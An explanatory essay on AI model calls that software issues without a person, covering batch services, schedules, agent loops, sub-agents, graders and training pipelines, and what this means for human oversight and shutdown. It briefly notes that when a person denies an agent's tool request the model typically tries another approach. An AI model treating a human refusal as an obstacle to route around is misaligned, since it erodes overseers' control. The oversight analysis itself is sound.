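# AI calls issued by software: batch jobs, scheduled pipelines and models calling models

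## The claim that a person starts every AI call

A person or a program sends an AI language model some text, the model returns some text, and nothing more happens until the next request. Programs send requests on schedules and in bulk, and much AI use consists of requests that nobody typed and whose answers nobody is waiting for. One line of argument about AI safety depends on the natural assumption that the sender is a person at a chat window.

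Suppose a clerk at a gas company pastes a written complaint into a chat window at three in the afternoon and asks for a three-sentence summary. At two the next morning, a program fetches the same complaint from the company's database and sends it to the same model with the same instruction. Apart from any standing text the chat product adds, the model receives the same words both times and returns much the same summary. Those words don't show whether anyone is there to read it.

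Each exchange is a *call*, one request to a model and the response it returns. The nightly program makes its calls through an *API*, the interface software uses to reach a model. With each call it sends an *API key*, a secret code that identifies the account the provider will charge. Providers count and bill text in *tokens*. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word complaint is roughly 400 tokens. The clerk's call and the program's differ only in their *trigger*, the event that causes the sending. The clerk's trigger was a keystroke, and the program's was a clock reaching 2 a.m. An arriving file or another model's output can also be a trigger.

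The API key does little to identify a person behind a call. Companies keep it on a server, where any number of programs can use it, and OpenAI's *Production best practices* explains that usage counts against an organization. OpenAI also lets companies set up a service account for the software itself, so a program doesn't need an employee's credentials. The provider can therefore see who pays for a call, but not whether anyone at the company knows it took place.

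### Where the claim comes from

The claim is roughly that a model does nothing until somebody queries it, and that people do the querying. On this view, people are naturally placed to oversee the model, because they see its inputs and outputs, and to shut it down, because they can stop querying it.

The easiest part of the claim to defend is that models wait for input. *Transforming Agency* (2024), a philosophical study of systems like ChatGPT, describes them as "fundamentally reactive" and observes that they can often identify their own errors when asked but never notice them unprompted. Both points concern the need for a prompt, which a program can supply as well as a person.

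The picture of a person asking an AI for an answer owes much to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's model case of a tool, in a passage that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user "to consider, use and export or discard as I wish". Karnofsky then reduces the difference to two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed body of data. A tool then summarizes the calculation in a user-friendly way, with the likely outcomes and the alternatives, while an agent executes the action.

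So the definition depends on what happens to the answer, not on who or what sent the question. It does involve a person, since a user-friendly summary needs a user, but that person's essential job is to read. Karnofsky was willing to reduce even the reading, by letting people stop reviewing certain steps in data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* dates the idea to 2011, when Karnofsky debated it with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Their emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) deal more directly with who makes the request. In them, Karnofsky describes the tool in a few lines of code. The program uses the user's input to build a way of scoring outcomes, predicts and scores the result of every possible action, and reports the action with the best score. The code has a user at the start and a reader at the end,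 but no line checks that the input came from a human.

Tallinn objected that someone could make a harmless adviser part of a system that acts just by connecting a trivial "master" program, a loop that queries the adviser repeatedly in pursuit of some measurable goal. He asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop is easy, and Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky argued that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and that people don't connect software up to act until they are very confident that doing so is safe. Tallinn also asked whether competing groups would feel pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that they would, but didn't think this was very relevant.

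That is a forecast about how people will behave. Karnofsky acknowledged this near the end of the exchange, attributing the disagreement more to philosophy and "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use such a system than to computer science. If the claim depends on people choosing to stay at the keyboard, it can be checked by looking at whether they have stayed.

K. Eric Drexler's account leaves even less room for the claim that a person starts every AI call. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that we think of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, whereas earlier writers had imagined a single mind with goals. A service is a task performed for a client, and Drexler adds that in software engineering both client and server may be "computational processes". On this account, complex services will be clients of narrower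 ones, much as a firm hires subcontractors. Drexler also warns against the tacit assumption, drawn from biology, that an AI system must exist continuously. It could instead be "instantiated on demand", and that demand can come from a program.

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) wrote that current systems apply intelligence to tasks "when prompted or given a role", but did not specify who gives the prompt or role. The same essay describes compound systems in which dozens of models may come into existence for a brief task and coordinate with one another. The models in such a system presumably get many of their prompts from its other parts.

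Both writers hold that the system acts on request, but neither asserts that a person issues each query. Anyone who reads "on request" as "at a person's request" has added a factual premise. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to that premise. It compares a bare model to the part of a thermostat that encodes how switches affect temperature, without the sensor and the switch. "Currently, there is usually a human in the loop", the paper continues, to manage the link with the world. It then immediately turns to agents that reach the world through "humanless interfaces". The hedged remark about a human in the loop describes how people used models in 2024 and could become outdated.

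### Four things a person can start

The claim that a person starts every AI call is ambiguous, partly because "start" can refer to starting a call, a run, a standing job or a deployment.

A clerk who pastes in a complaint and presses Enter starts one AI call. Each new call requires the clerk to do this again, so the calls stop when the clerk goes home.

Now suppose the clerk asks an AI agent to find out why complaints from one district have doubled. An *agent* is a model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output decides the next step and with it the next call. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe the design as "repeatedly calling an LLM" (a large language model) to perform different cognitive tasks. Suppose the agent makes sixty calls as it searches the database, reads some complaints, looks up the maintenance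 records and drafts a report. The clerk wrote the text that started the *run*, meaning the whole task, but the software assembled the other fifty-nine requests from the model's earlier output and the results of its searches. In 2011, Karnofsky sketched a similar loop that modifies its own prediction function, recalculates, and shows its owner a result only when the result is good enough.

The 2 a.m. program is a *standing job*. An employee, who may since have left the company, set it up once, and it has run every night since. At 400 complaints a night, it makes 146,000 calls a year. The employee never saw the text of those requests, because customers had not yet written most of the complaints when the employee set up the job.

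A *deployment* is even more remote from the individual calls. A manager signs a contract with a provider, has somebody create a key, sets a budget, and allows departments to connect their systems to the model. The manager may be held responsible for that decision, but has not chosen the jobs, let alone the calls.

It is easy to show that a person started the deployment and much harder to show that a person started a given call, and an argument can slide from one to the other without anybody noticing. The slide matters most for shutdown. When a person sends each call, doing nothing is enough to stop them. With a standing job, doing nothing is how the calls continue, and somebody has to remember that the job exists and then go and switch it off. (Whether setting a timetable counts as starting every call that follows from it is a dispute of its own.)

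### Starting, reading and approving

A driver using Google Maps types in a destination, looks at the route, and decides whether to take it, all within a few seconds. These are separate steps, but they can look like a single act of control because one person does them all. In automated use, one person no longer does all three.

A supervisor at the gas company may read the overnight summaries at nine o'clock without having started any of the calls. The clerk who started the sixty-call run may read the final report but not the steps behind it. Perhaps nobody reads the nightly output. For example, a program sends the model each complaint with a question about whether it looks justified, and the model only returns yes or no. The program stores the answer, and a second program pays a refund if the answer is yes and the sum is under fifty dollars. No person started the call, read the answer or approved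 the payment.

A person can also approve an AI system's actions without starting any of its calls. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, proposes a rule for systems that act: a component capable of making things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which one it executes. A confirmation step comes between proposal and execution, and each confirmed intent must lead to exactly one effect. The software refuses requests it cannot support instead of improvising a similar action. Under this rule, a program could send every call and a person would still decide whether each action is executed. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, because the system built for it returns values and does not act. According to the paper, tool-using agents now routinely execute effects based on "an inference no one inspected".

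Drexler's travel-planning example is similar. In what he calls open agency, AI systems propose alternatives, advise on the choice and then carry out a bounded task, such as making the reservations, "with opportunities for oversight". The opportunity lies in the choice between proposals. For automated AI research, Drexler separates three human roles. *Participation* means acting inside the loop, where a person may slow it down. *Guidance* means setting objectives and assessing results. *Monitoring* means watching the process in order to be able to step in. Drexler treats participation as optional and places guidance and monitoring outside the loop, so his scheme of oversight does not need a person to start each call.

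This is awkward for the claim. Its conclusion is about oversight, which requires someone to read or approve the output, but its premise establishes at most that someone starts the call.

### Calls without a person, and agents

Calls that no person sends come in several kinds. A *batch job* is a file of many calls that a program or a person submits for the provider to process later, without anyone waiting for each answer. Scheduled calls go out at set times, often as one step in a *pipeline*, a fixed sequence of steps that software runs on data. In labelling, a program sends items such as complaints or photographs to a model and stores the category the model returns. In a *model-to-model call*, a model writes the request or only a model receives the answer. These kinds overlap. For example, a scheduled labelling job sent as a batch belongs to three.

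Software can issue a call with no person behind it without being an agent, and it can be an agent even when a person is behind the call. In the table below, a call has a person behind it if a person's act triggers that particular call.

| | Not an agent: the output does not decide the next call | Agent: the output decides the next call |
|---|---|---|
| **Person behind the call** | A chat question: the clerk asks for a summary and gets one | A supervised coding agent: a programmer approves each step before the software sends the next call |
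| **No person behind the call** | A one-shot labelling job: a program sends each complaint once and stores the category | An unattended agent: the loop runs on, with nobody approving the steps |

Arguments about tools and agents tend to overlook the labelling job. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and contrasts systems that have some of it with "passive" ones. A model that sorts complaints into categories is about as passive as AI gets, yet it may handle a hundred thousand of them without anyone typing anything. It also doesn't fit neatly into Karnofsky's scheme, because it fills in a column rather than executing an action or showing its reasoning to a user.

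*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) provides an unusually pure example of unattended agents. The researchers gave agents a persistent memory and a continuous loop of reasoning, action and self-feedback, but no task, and let them run for long periods without intervention. Each agent either built projects, investigated its own methods or developed philosophical ideas. The researchers attributed these habits more to training data and design than to any self-awareness. The researchers started the runs, but no person was behind the individual calls that followed.

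Both properties belong mostly to the software around the model, so the same model can appear in all four cells of the table. If the programmer in the table turns off step-by-step approval, the coding agent moves to the bottom row, even though the model and the task stay the same. Changes to the surrounding software can also move a model between columns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes keeping a predictive model free of goals and placing any agency in "explicit, audited Scaffold code" or in human processes outside the model. A commenter on *Role architectures* argued that although training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers, most of the agency comes from a "tiny bit of glue code" that one developer can write.

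The boundary between the columns is also imprecise. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, treats agency as a matter of degree. It notes that most definitions have an agent working on behalf of "a user or another system", which leaves open whether the agent is working for a person.

Disputes over whether AI is "just a tool" are usually about whether AI systems are agents. For example, If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* answers the tool view partly by pointing out that the labs are trying to make their systems agentic. Someone could accept or reject that reply without learning whether people send the calls. If the gas company banned agents, its nightly program would comply with the ban and still run at 2 a.m.

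## How batch jobs, schedules and labelling pipelines issue calls

The gas company's nightly program writes a request for each of its 400 complaints into one file, submits the file as a batch job, and collects the answers later. It could send the complaints one at a time and wait a few seconds for each answer, but nobody will look at the summaries before nine in the morning, and the big providers sell a cheaper service for work that isn't urgent.

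### From request file to output file

OpenAI's *Batch API*, the company's guide to this service, starts with the request file, which is plain text with one call on each line. Slightly shortened, a line from the gas company's file might look like this:

```
{"custom_id": "complaint-0217", "url": "/v1/responses", "body": {"model": "gpt-6-luna", "input": "Summarize this complaint in three sentences: ..."}}
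```

Each line in a batch job's input file starts with a label that the program makes up, which must be unique within the file. The rest of the line contains the address, model and text that the program would have sent if it had made the call individually. Every line in a file has to use the same model.

The program uploads the file, and OpenAI returns an ID for it. A second request creates the batch, giving the file's ID and a completion window, which must be 24 hours. OpenAI then checks the file. If the file doesn't pass, the batch ends with the status "failed". Otherwise the status changes to "in progress" while the model processes the lines, to "finalizing" while OpenAI prepares the results, and then to "completed". The program can check the status at any time, and usually does so on a timer.

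The answers come back in an output file, one line per successful call. They may be in a different order from the requests, so the program uses the labels to match each summary to its complaint. A batch can be marked "completed" even if some of its calls failed. The failed calls go into a separate error file, and if no code reads that file, the complaints in those calls will never get a summary.

A batch can also end as "expired", if the 24 hours ran out before it finished, or "cancelled", if a person or program stopped it. In both cases OpenAI returns the completed answers and, according to its *Batch API FAQ*, charges for them.

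One OpenAI batch can hold up to 50,000 calls, in a file of up to 200 MB, and a customer can create up to 2,000 batches an hour. That would allow 100 million calls an hour, but OpenAI also caps the amount of text a customer can have waiting in the queue, and most customers would presumably reach that cap long before. These limits are separate from the ones on ordinary calls, so the gas company can run a huge job at any hour without using up the allowance that its clerks' chat tools depend on.

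An employee or a program can carry out every one of these steps, and the provider's record looks the same either way. OpenAI's technical reference, *Batches*, lists 22 fields for each batch. Nine are times, and none is reserved for identifying the person or program that requested the work. Customers can add their own notes. The sample note in a June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Batch API* is "nightly eval job" (an eval is a test of a model). Such a job presumably starts on a schedule.

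### Why waiting costs less

OpenAI now sells the same model at several speeds and prices, and charges half the standard price for a batch. In late November 2026, it listed these prices for a million input tokens, the text a customer sends, on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. The two background prices follow from OpenAI's discounts of 30 and 40 percent for those windows.

| Service | Price per million input tokens |
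|---|---|
| Ultrafast | $24 (rising to $48 in March 2027) |
| Fast | $16 |
| Standard | $8 |
| Background, within two hours | $5.60 |
| Background, within eight hours | $4.80 |
| Batch, within 24 hours | $4 |

One reason providers discount calls that can wait is that they need enough chips for their busiest hour, and those chips cost nearly as much when idle. Providers can run these calls when demand is low, using chips that would otherwise sit idle.

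The other reason is how servers divide requests among their chips. A server can spread one request over several chips to answer it quickly, but the chips then spend much of their time exchanging data. If each chip works on its own requests instead, the server gets more done in total, but each customer waits longer. Hidayetoglu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *Shift Parallelism*, using servers with eight chips and requests of about 4,000 tokens. With one widely used open model, the arrangement that gave quick answers processed 46 percent less text per second in total. A customer who doesn't mind waiting therefore lets the provider get almost twice as much work out of the same machines. The 46 percent loss is close to the batch discount, although the match may be a coincidence.

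The batch discount gives companies a reason to arrange their work so that nobody is waiting for the results. A team that has been sending calls while somebody watches can halve its bill by putting them in a file to be processed overnight.

### Anthropic's and Google's batch services

Anthropic and Google offer batch services much like OpenAI's, at the same discount. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing* and Google's *Batch API*, the main differences are the size limits and what happens when a batch runs out of time.

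| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most calls in one batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | Depends on file size |
| Largest submission | 200 MB | 256 MB | 2 GB |
| Price against standard | Half | Half | Half |
| Expires after | 24 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours (the target is 24) |
| Answers finished before expiry | Returned | Returned | Lost |

The windows are upper limits. Anthropic reports that most of its batches finish in less than an hour, and Google that most take much less than a day. Anthropic's maximum batch size is now ten times the 10,000 queries given in *Introducing the Message Batches API* when the service launched in October 2024.

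Anthropic doesn't report mistakes in individual requests until the whole batch has ended, so a company could send 100,000 faulty requests before finding out. Anthropic therefore advises customers to test a request as an ordinary call first. If a developer runs that test by hand, it may be the only call in the project that a person sends and whose answer a person reads. Anthropic also warns that a batch may go slightly over the spending limit a customer has set, because so many calls run at once.

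A batched call can use tools as well as return text. Google's guide shows a batch in which one request has web search switched on, and Anthropic allows tool use, in which the model outputs a request for an outside program to run. In both services, a batched request can do what a chat message can, except get an immediate reply.

### Clocks and events

Something still has to create the batch. The oldest way to do it without a person is a clock. Computers that run Linux or similar systems come with a scheduler called cron, which reads a list of entries and starts programs at the times given. The gas company's entry might be:

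```
0 2 * * * /opt/complaints/summarize.sh
```

The five items before the program's name stand for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, and an asterisk means "every". This line therefore runs the program that summarizes complaints at 2:00 a.m. every day. The employee could just as easily have typed `*/15` for the minute and an asterisk for the hour, and the program would then run every fifteen minutes, or 35,040 times a year.

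The entry has no field for a year or an end date. It is a *standing instruction*, a human instruction that keeps producing calls until someone withdraws it.

An event can trigger a model call, just as a schedule can. When a customer posts a review of a kettle, the shop's website stores it as a new row in a database, and many databases can run a program whenever a row is added. That program can send the review to a model a moment later. The customer's action triggered the call, but the customer may not know that the shop uses a model. A new file can also trigger a call. For example, when a scanner saves an invoice to a folder, software that monitors the folder can send the invoice to a model to extract the amount and the due date. An incoming email can trigger a call too, and a machine may have sent that email.

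The end of one job can also trigger the next. Google lets customers register a web address that receives an automatic notice when a batch succeeds or fails. A program at that address can collect the answers, pick out the complaints that mention a smell of gas, and submit a second batch that asks about those in more detail. When the second batch is submitted then depends on how busy Google's machines were that night.

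Software also issues calls when earlier ones fail. If a provider is too busy to accept a request, well-written software tries again. OpenAI's *Flex processing*, which describes a cheap service that sometimes runs out of capacity, recommends "exponential backoff", in which the program waits longer after each failure, say one second, then two, then four. Some services retry automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Batch inference with Gemini*, so the customer doesn't have to write the retry code.

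Retries are usually harmless, but they can duplicate calls. Google warns that if a program sends the same request to create a batch twice, it gets two batches. Suppose a program submits 50,000 calls, Google accepts them, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The program gets no reply, so it submits the batch again, and Google runs and bills for 100,000 calls. The program does this because of a retry rule that somebody wrote, perhaps years ago, without anyone deciding to make each call twice.

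### Tasks that an assistant runs later

Until recently, setting up a job like this took some programming, but now anyone with a chat assistant can do it in a sentence. ChatGPT's version is called scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends doing the work once in an ordinary chat, correcting it until the result looks right, and then telling ChatGPT when to run it again. In OpenAI's example, the user connects their email and calendar so that ChatGPT can prepare briefings for upcoming meetings. The user can review each run in a tab that works like an inbox.

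*OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) reported three types of scheduled task: tasks that run once, tasks that repeat, and monitoring tasks, which check for a change and notify the user only if they find one. Someone who asks ChatGPT to check every morning whether a sold-out concert has new tickets may hear nothing for a year, even though the task will have run 365 times and made at least one call each time.

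ChatGPT tasks can also start from an event in a connected app. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* tells users to check the account, the event, any conditions and the instructions before relying on an event-triggered task. A task may pause when it reaches an action that needs approval. Users can share event-triggered tasks, so the recipient may be running instructions that someone else wrote.

OpenAI limits users to a small number of active tasks. Free users and those on the cheap Go plan can have three, Plus subscribers five, and Business and Edu customers ten. In June 2026, SQ Magazine reported a limit of fifteen for Pro and Enterprise users. A Plus subscriber with five daily tasks would get 1,825 runs a year from five requests.

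OpenAI offers developers who build agents, including coding agents, a tool called automations, which lets an agent schedule its own follow-ups within a session. For example, a coding agent that has started a slow set of tests could arrange to check the results in twenty minutes. A clock still triggers each follow-up, but the model chooses the time and number of follow-ups, rather than the programmer who opened the session.

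### Two million reviews

One person's command can lead to millions of calls. Suppose an online shop wants to sort 2 million customer reviews into categories such as "late delivery", "broken on arrival" or "happy". With one call per review and 50,000 calls per file, this takes 40 files. An employee writes a program that reads the reviews, builds and uploads the files, and creates a batch for each one, then starts the program with one command. If the reviews contain more text than OpenAI will queue, the program holds some files back and submits them as the queue clears, perhaps over several days.

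*Calls per human act* is the number of calls that follow from the most recent thing a person did to cause them. Here it is 2 million. The employee probably read a few dozen answers while testing the program. Reading all the reviews at fifteen seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

Classifying every review the shop has ever received would cost $35. If a review averages 150 words, or 200 tokens, the instructions and list of categories add 100 tokens, and the answer takes 10, the job uses 600 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. In early November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with batch jobs at half price. At those rates, the input costs $30 and the output $5.

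That figure assumes that the employee has turned off the model's reasoning, as OpenAI does in its sample file. Otherwise the model may write out some working before it answers, which would make the output cost more. The choice of model affects the cost much more, because the same job would cost $2,800 on GPT-6.2 Astra. Prices also fall quickly. At the September 2026 prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*, the job would have cost $72 on GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model of the time.

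New reviews keep arriving, so the employee adds a schedule entry like the gas company's. Each night the program collects the day's 5,000 new reviews and submits them as one batch. That makes 1,825,000 calls a year without anyone having to do anything more. After 400 nights the schedule has sent as many calls as the original command did, and it keeps running.

The nightly run costs about nine cents, or $32 a year, which probably makes it harder to notice. Somebody would have to explain a $10,000-a-month job in a budget meeting, but no finance department would ask about nine cents. If the shop stops using the categories, the program may well keep filling them in.

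The number of mistakes also grows with the size of the job. If the model mislabelled 2 percent of the reviews, the database would start with 40,000 wrong labels and gain another 100 each night. One wrong label on a kettle review hardly matters, but it matters more if the shop decides which products to recall by counting the reviews labelled "dangerous".

Providers give real examples of these jobs, but tend to describe their purpose more than their size. Google's *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* names Reforged Labs, a video-understanding company that uses a Gemini model to analyze and label "vast quantities of video ads monthly". Anthropic's launch post mentions that developers often have Claude analyze customer feedback in bulk, and its current guide adds the moderation of large volumes of user-generated content. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*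 argued that lower prices could make it economical to classify customer interactions "broadly". All of these companies have something to sell, but the arithmetic above suggests that OpenAI is right about the economics, since there isn't much reason to label only a sample when each label costs less than two thousandths of a cent.

The number of calls also depends on how many questions the shop puts in each request. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Decisions API has accepted up to 400 questions per request to GPT-6 Luna. If the shop could put one review in each question, the same 2 million labels would need only 5,000 calls, and the employee would have read just as few of them. A count of calls can therefore understate how much a model decides with no one present.

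### Interactive and batch requests

Companies that run models have to handle the shop's 2 million reviews on the same kind of machines that answer people in chat windows. Hidayetoglu and colleagues at the data company Snowflake describe two main classes of request in production. Interactive requests arrive one or a few at a time, and the goal is to start the answer soon and continue it quickly. Batch requests arrive "thousands to millions at once", and the goal is to finish the last one as soon as possible. Their example of a batch workload is a program that judges the sentiment of text stored in a database, which is close to the shop's job.

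Batch jobs and live questions interfere with each other. If 50,000 reviews arrive just before a clerk's question, the clerk may have to wait behind them. One solution is to use separate machines for each, but Hidayetoglu and colleagues object that this doubles the number of servers. Their system, Shift Parallelism, uses one set of machines and changes how the chips divide the work. At each step the software counts the tokens to process. If there are few, all the chips share the work in the way that produces each new word fastest. If the count passes a threshold, the software splits the text itself among the chips, which processes more text overall. It can switch in the middle of a job because both methods store the model's working memory of the text in the same layout.

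To test this, the researchers mixed a steady trickle of requests with four sudden bursts. On the new system, the median wait for the first word was about 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds on a standard system set up for volume and 3.9 seconds on one set up for speed, which was slowest because the bursts overwhelmed it. At its peak, the new system processed about 92 percent as much text per second as the one set up for volume. Snowflake now uses it in production.

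Hidayetoglu and colleagues class requests from agents as interactive, along with those from chatbots, so an interactive request need not have a person waiting on it. Their example is a coding agent that sends a few requests at a time in a closed loop to improve its own code. The agent needs quick answers because it can't take its next step without them, even when the programmer is asleep. Requests that an employee submits by hand as a batch are still batch requests, even if the employee checks on them all afternoon. The software that divides up the work only counts tokens, so it doesn't need data on whether a person is present.

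Prices show the same mixture. Sail Research, a smaller provider, prices its models by how long a request can wait. The largest discounts, roughly 60 to 80 percent, are for batch work that it runs when it can. It recommends its fastest service when a person is waiting or when one step of an agent is holding up the next.

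## How models call other models

The gas company's nightly job makes one call for each complaint, so the number of calls is known in advance. When a model's output helps decide what happens next, the number isn't known until the work is finished. The clerk's question about one district took sixty calls, but it could have taken fifteen or four hundred, depending on what was found in the database.

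The table lists the main arrangements in which a model's output leads to another call or goes only to a model or program.

| Arrangement | Who writes the prompt | Who receives the answer | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | A person writes the first request, and software builds the later prompts from model output and tool results | The software, until a final message reaches the user | An answer that requests no tool |
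| Lead agent with sub-agents | The lead agent's model | The lead agent | The last sub-agent's report, then the lead agent's own final answer |
| Grader, filter or router | A program, which pastes another model's output into a template | A program, or the model that did the work | The last item to check |
| Generator of training data | A program, sometimes using text from another model | A data file | A target number of examples |
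| Reinforcement learning and evaluation | A program, from a stored set of tasks | A grader, then the training software or a table of scores | The last planned task or training step |

### The agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, is a typical example of the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, and the user's message. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

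Each new prompt therefore repeats the previous one and adds a little. The provider can reuse its earlier work on the repeated part and charge less for those tokens, which are called *cached tokens*. Long loops would cost much more without this discount.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short run in which a programmer's single request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", leads the software to call the model four times. The model's first answer requests a test run, which shows three failures. The second requests the contents of two files. The third requests a change to one of them and another test run, which succeeds. The fourth reports that the bug is fixed.

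GitHub's *The agent loop* describes how the company's Copilot coding agent calls its model. The developer's application sends the first prompt. A program that GitHub describes as "purely mechanical" then runs the tools and makes every further call. The model's output determines whether there is another call. Each pass through the loop makes exactly one call, so a developer can count the calls in the log.

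However, that log can label a message as coming from the user when no user wrote or saw it. In Copilot's autopilot mode, which lets it run on its own, if the model stops without marking the task as complete, the software sends it a message with the user label. The message contains instructions to keep working and to make decisions where it has open questions. Codex also uses the user label for a message in which the software describes the current folder.

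When a person denies a tool request in Anthropic's loop, the software passes the refusal back to the model as the tool's result, so even a refusal can produce another call. The model typically tries another approach, and the run continues.

A long Codex run can exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, so Codex has to replace the conversation with a shorter version. Bolin recalls that users originally had to type a command for this, which sent the model an extra request for a summary. Codex now sends that request automatically when the conversation passes a set length.

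### Lead agents and sub-agents

An agent's loop can include a tool that starts other agents. The agent that calls the tool is the *lead agent*, and the agents it starts are its *sub-agents*, each with its own loop.

OpenAI's *Subagents* suggests trying sub-agents on a review of new code. The user lists six concerns, including security and bugs, and asks for one agent per concern. Codex starts the six agents, waits for all of them, and combines their findings into one response. The user can open a sub-agent's thread but doesn't need to. According to the guide, Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks, so here at least a person has chosen to use several agents.

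The person using a multi-agent system doesn't usually write the sub-agents' instructions. In 2025 Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent planned a search and created sub-agents to carry it out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's explanation that each sub-agent explores a different aspect of the question and condenses what it finds for the lead agent. According to ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks*, the early instructions were as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage", and agents duplicated one another's work or left gaps. Later instructions specified the objective, the output format, which tools to use and where the task ended. When a person types one line into such a system, the lead agent may write several detailed briefs for the sub-agents.

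Codex also has an experimental feature that starts one sub-agent for every row of a spreadsheet. The software fills in a template with the contents of each row, waits for the results, and writes them to a new spreadsheet. If the gas company used it on 400 complaints, it would start 400 sub-agents, and each could make many calls, while the batch job makes only one call per complaint.

In late May 2026 Anthropic released dynamic workflows. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes how they work: a person asks for a result, Claude writes a program, and the program calls and directs other agents. *Ingest*, a summary of the company's documentation, gives a maximum of 1,000 sub-agents per run, with 16 working at once. Anthropic's built-in research workflow runs in the background and gives the user a single report at the end.

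The company's main example is Jarred Sumner's use of dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that this produced about 750,000 lines of code in eleven days. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file. This is a vendor's showcase and presumably far from typical, but it shows that one person can start work on this scale.

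### Counting the calls

The number of calls per human act in such a system depends on four quantities. Let L be the number of steps the lead agent takes, n the number of sub-agents, S the number of steps each sub-agent takes, and c the number of checking calls per step, in which another model reviews what the agent has just done. Then:

calls per human act = (L + n × S) × (1 + c)

Suppose the clerk asks for a report on complaints across the whole region. The lead agent takes 20 steps, and five sub-agents, one for each district, take 30 each, for a total of 20 + 5 × 30 = 170 steps. Each step takes one call plus one checking call, so the clerk's instruction leads to 170 × 2 = 340 calls. The clerk may have asked for the five sub-agents, but the models' output determined how many steps each agent took. Somebody who set up the system, perhaps years earlier, added the checker that accounts for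 half the calls.

Extra layers of agents increase the total quickly. If each of the five sub-agents starts five of its own, and each of those also takes 30 steps, the extra 750 steps raise the total to 1,840 calls. A further layer raises it to 9,340. By default, Codex doesn't let sub-agents start their own sub-agents, and OpenAI warns that changing this can lead to "repeated fan-out". Even a single layer of 1,000 sub-agents, with the other numbers unchanged, would bring the total to 60,040 calls.

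This formula counts only the normal steps. Retries and requests to shorten a long conversation would add to the total. The formula also assumes that the clerk sends the agents nothing after the first instruction. If the clerk sends a correction after 200 of the 340 calls, the first 200 calls follow from the first instruction and the other 140 from the correction.

### Graders, filters and routers

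The checker in that example is a *grader*, a model that scores another model's work. A *filter* decides whether the work goes any further, and a *router* decides where it goes next. All three can return an answer as short as a number or a word.

Suppose the gas company uses a model to draft replies to customer complaints. A second model checks each draft for promises of money. If it finds one, the program sends the draft back to the first model with an instruction to remove the promise, then has the second model check again. Another model reads the incoming complaints and sends any that mention a smell of gas to a more capable model. One complaint might lead to five or six calls before anybody at the company sees a reply.

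A grader checks a fixed number of items unless a bad grade sends the work back, in which case the process repeats until the work passes. Sumner's translation of Bun included such a loop, which made repairs until the program built cleanly and passed its tests. If the test is wrong, good work may never pass, so the loop needs another stopping condition.

Grading calls can also run long after the work they grade. For *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex use without reading users' messages. They had automated classifiers label the requests by type of work and estimate how long an experienced person would need for a sample of them. When they compared one classifier's labels with job titles, it had put more than 90 percent of a small sample of engineers in the developer category. The users had started the Codex tasks but not the calls that classified them,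 and the results went into a set of statistics.

### Training data and calls inside laboratories

Models also write text for other models to learn from. Suppose a developer wants 100,000 realistic complaints, each with the correct category, to train a small model for the gas company. A program prompts a large model to write a complaint about a late engineer, then an angry one about a bill, and so on. A second model discards the unconvincing ones. If it discards half, the program needs 200,000 writing calls and 200,000 filtering calls. The training software processes all the complaints that are kept, but the developer might read only fifty.

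AI laboratories also make calls when they train models by *reinforcement learning*. In this method, software gives a model a task, collects several attempts, and scores them. It then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For example, a training run with 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 20 steps per attempt would involve 3.2 million calls. If a model graded each attempt once, that would add 160,000. Staff choose the tasks and start the run, but nobody is waiting for the answers, which are used to change the model.

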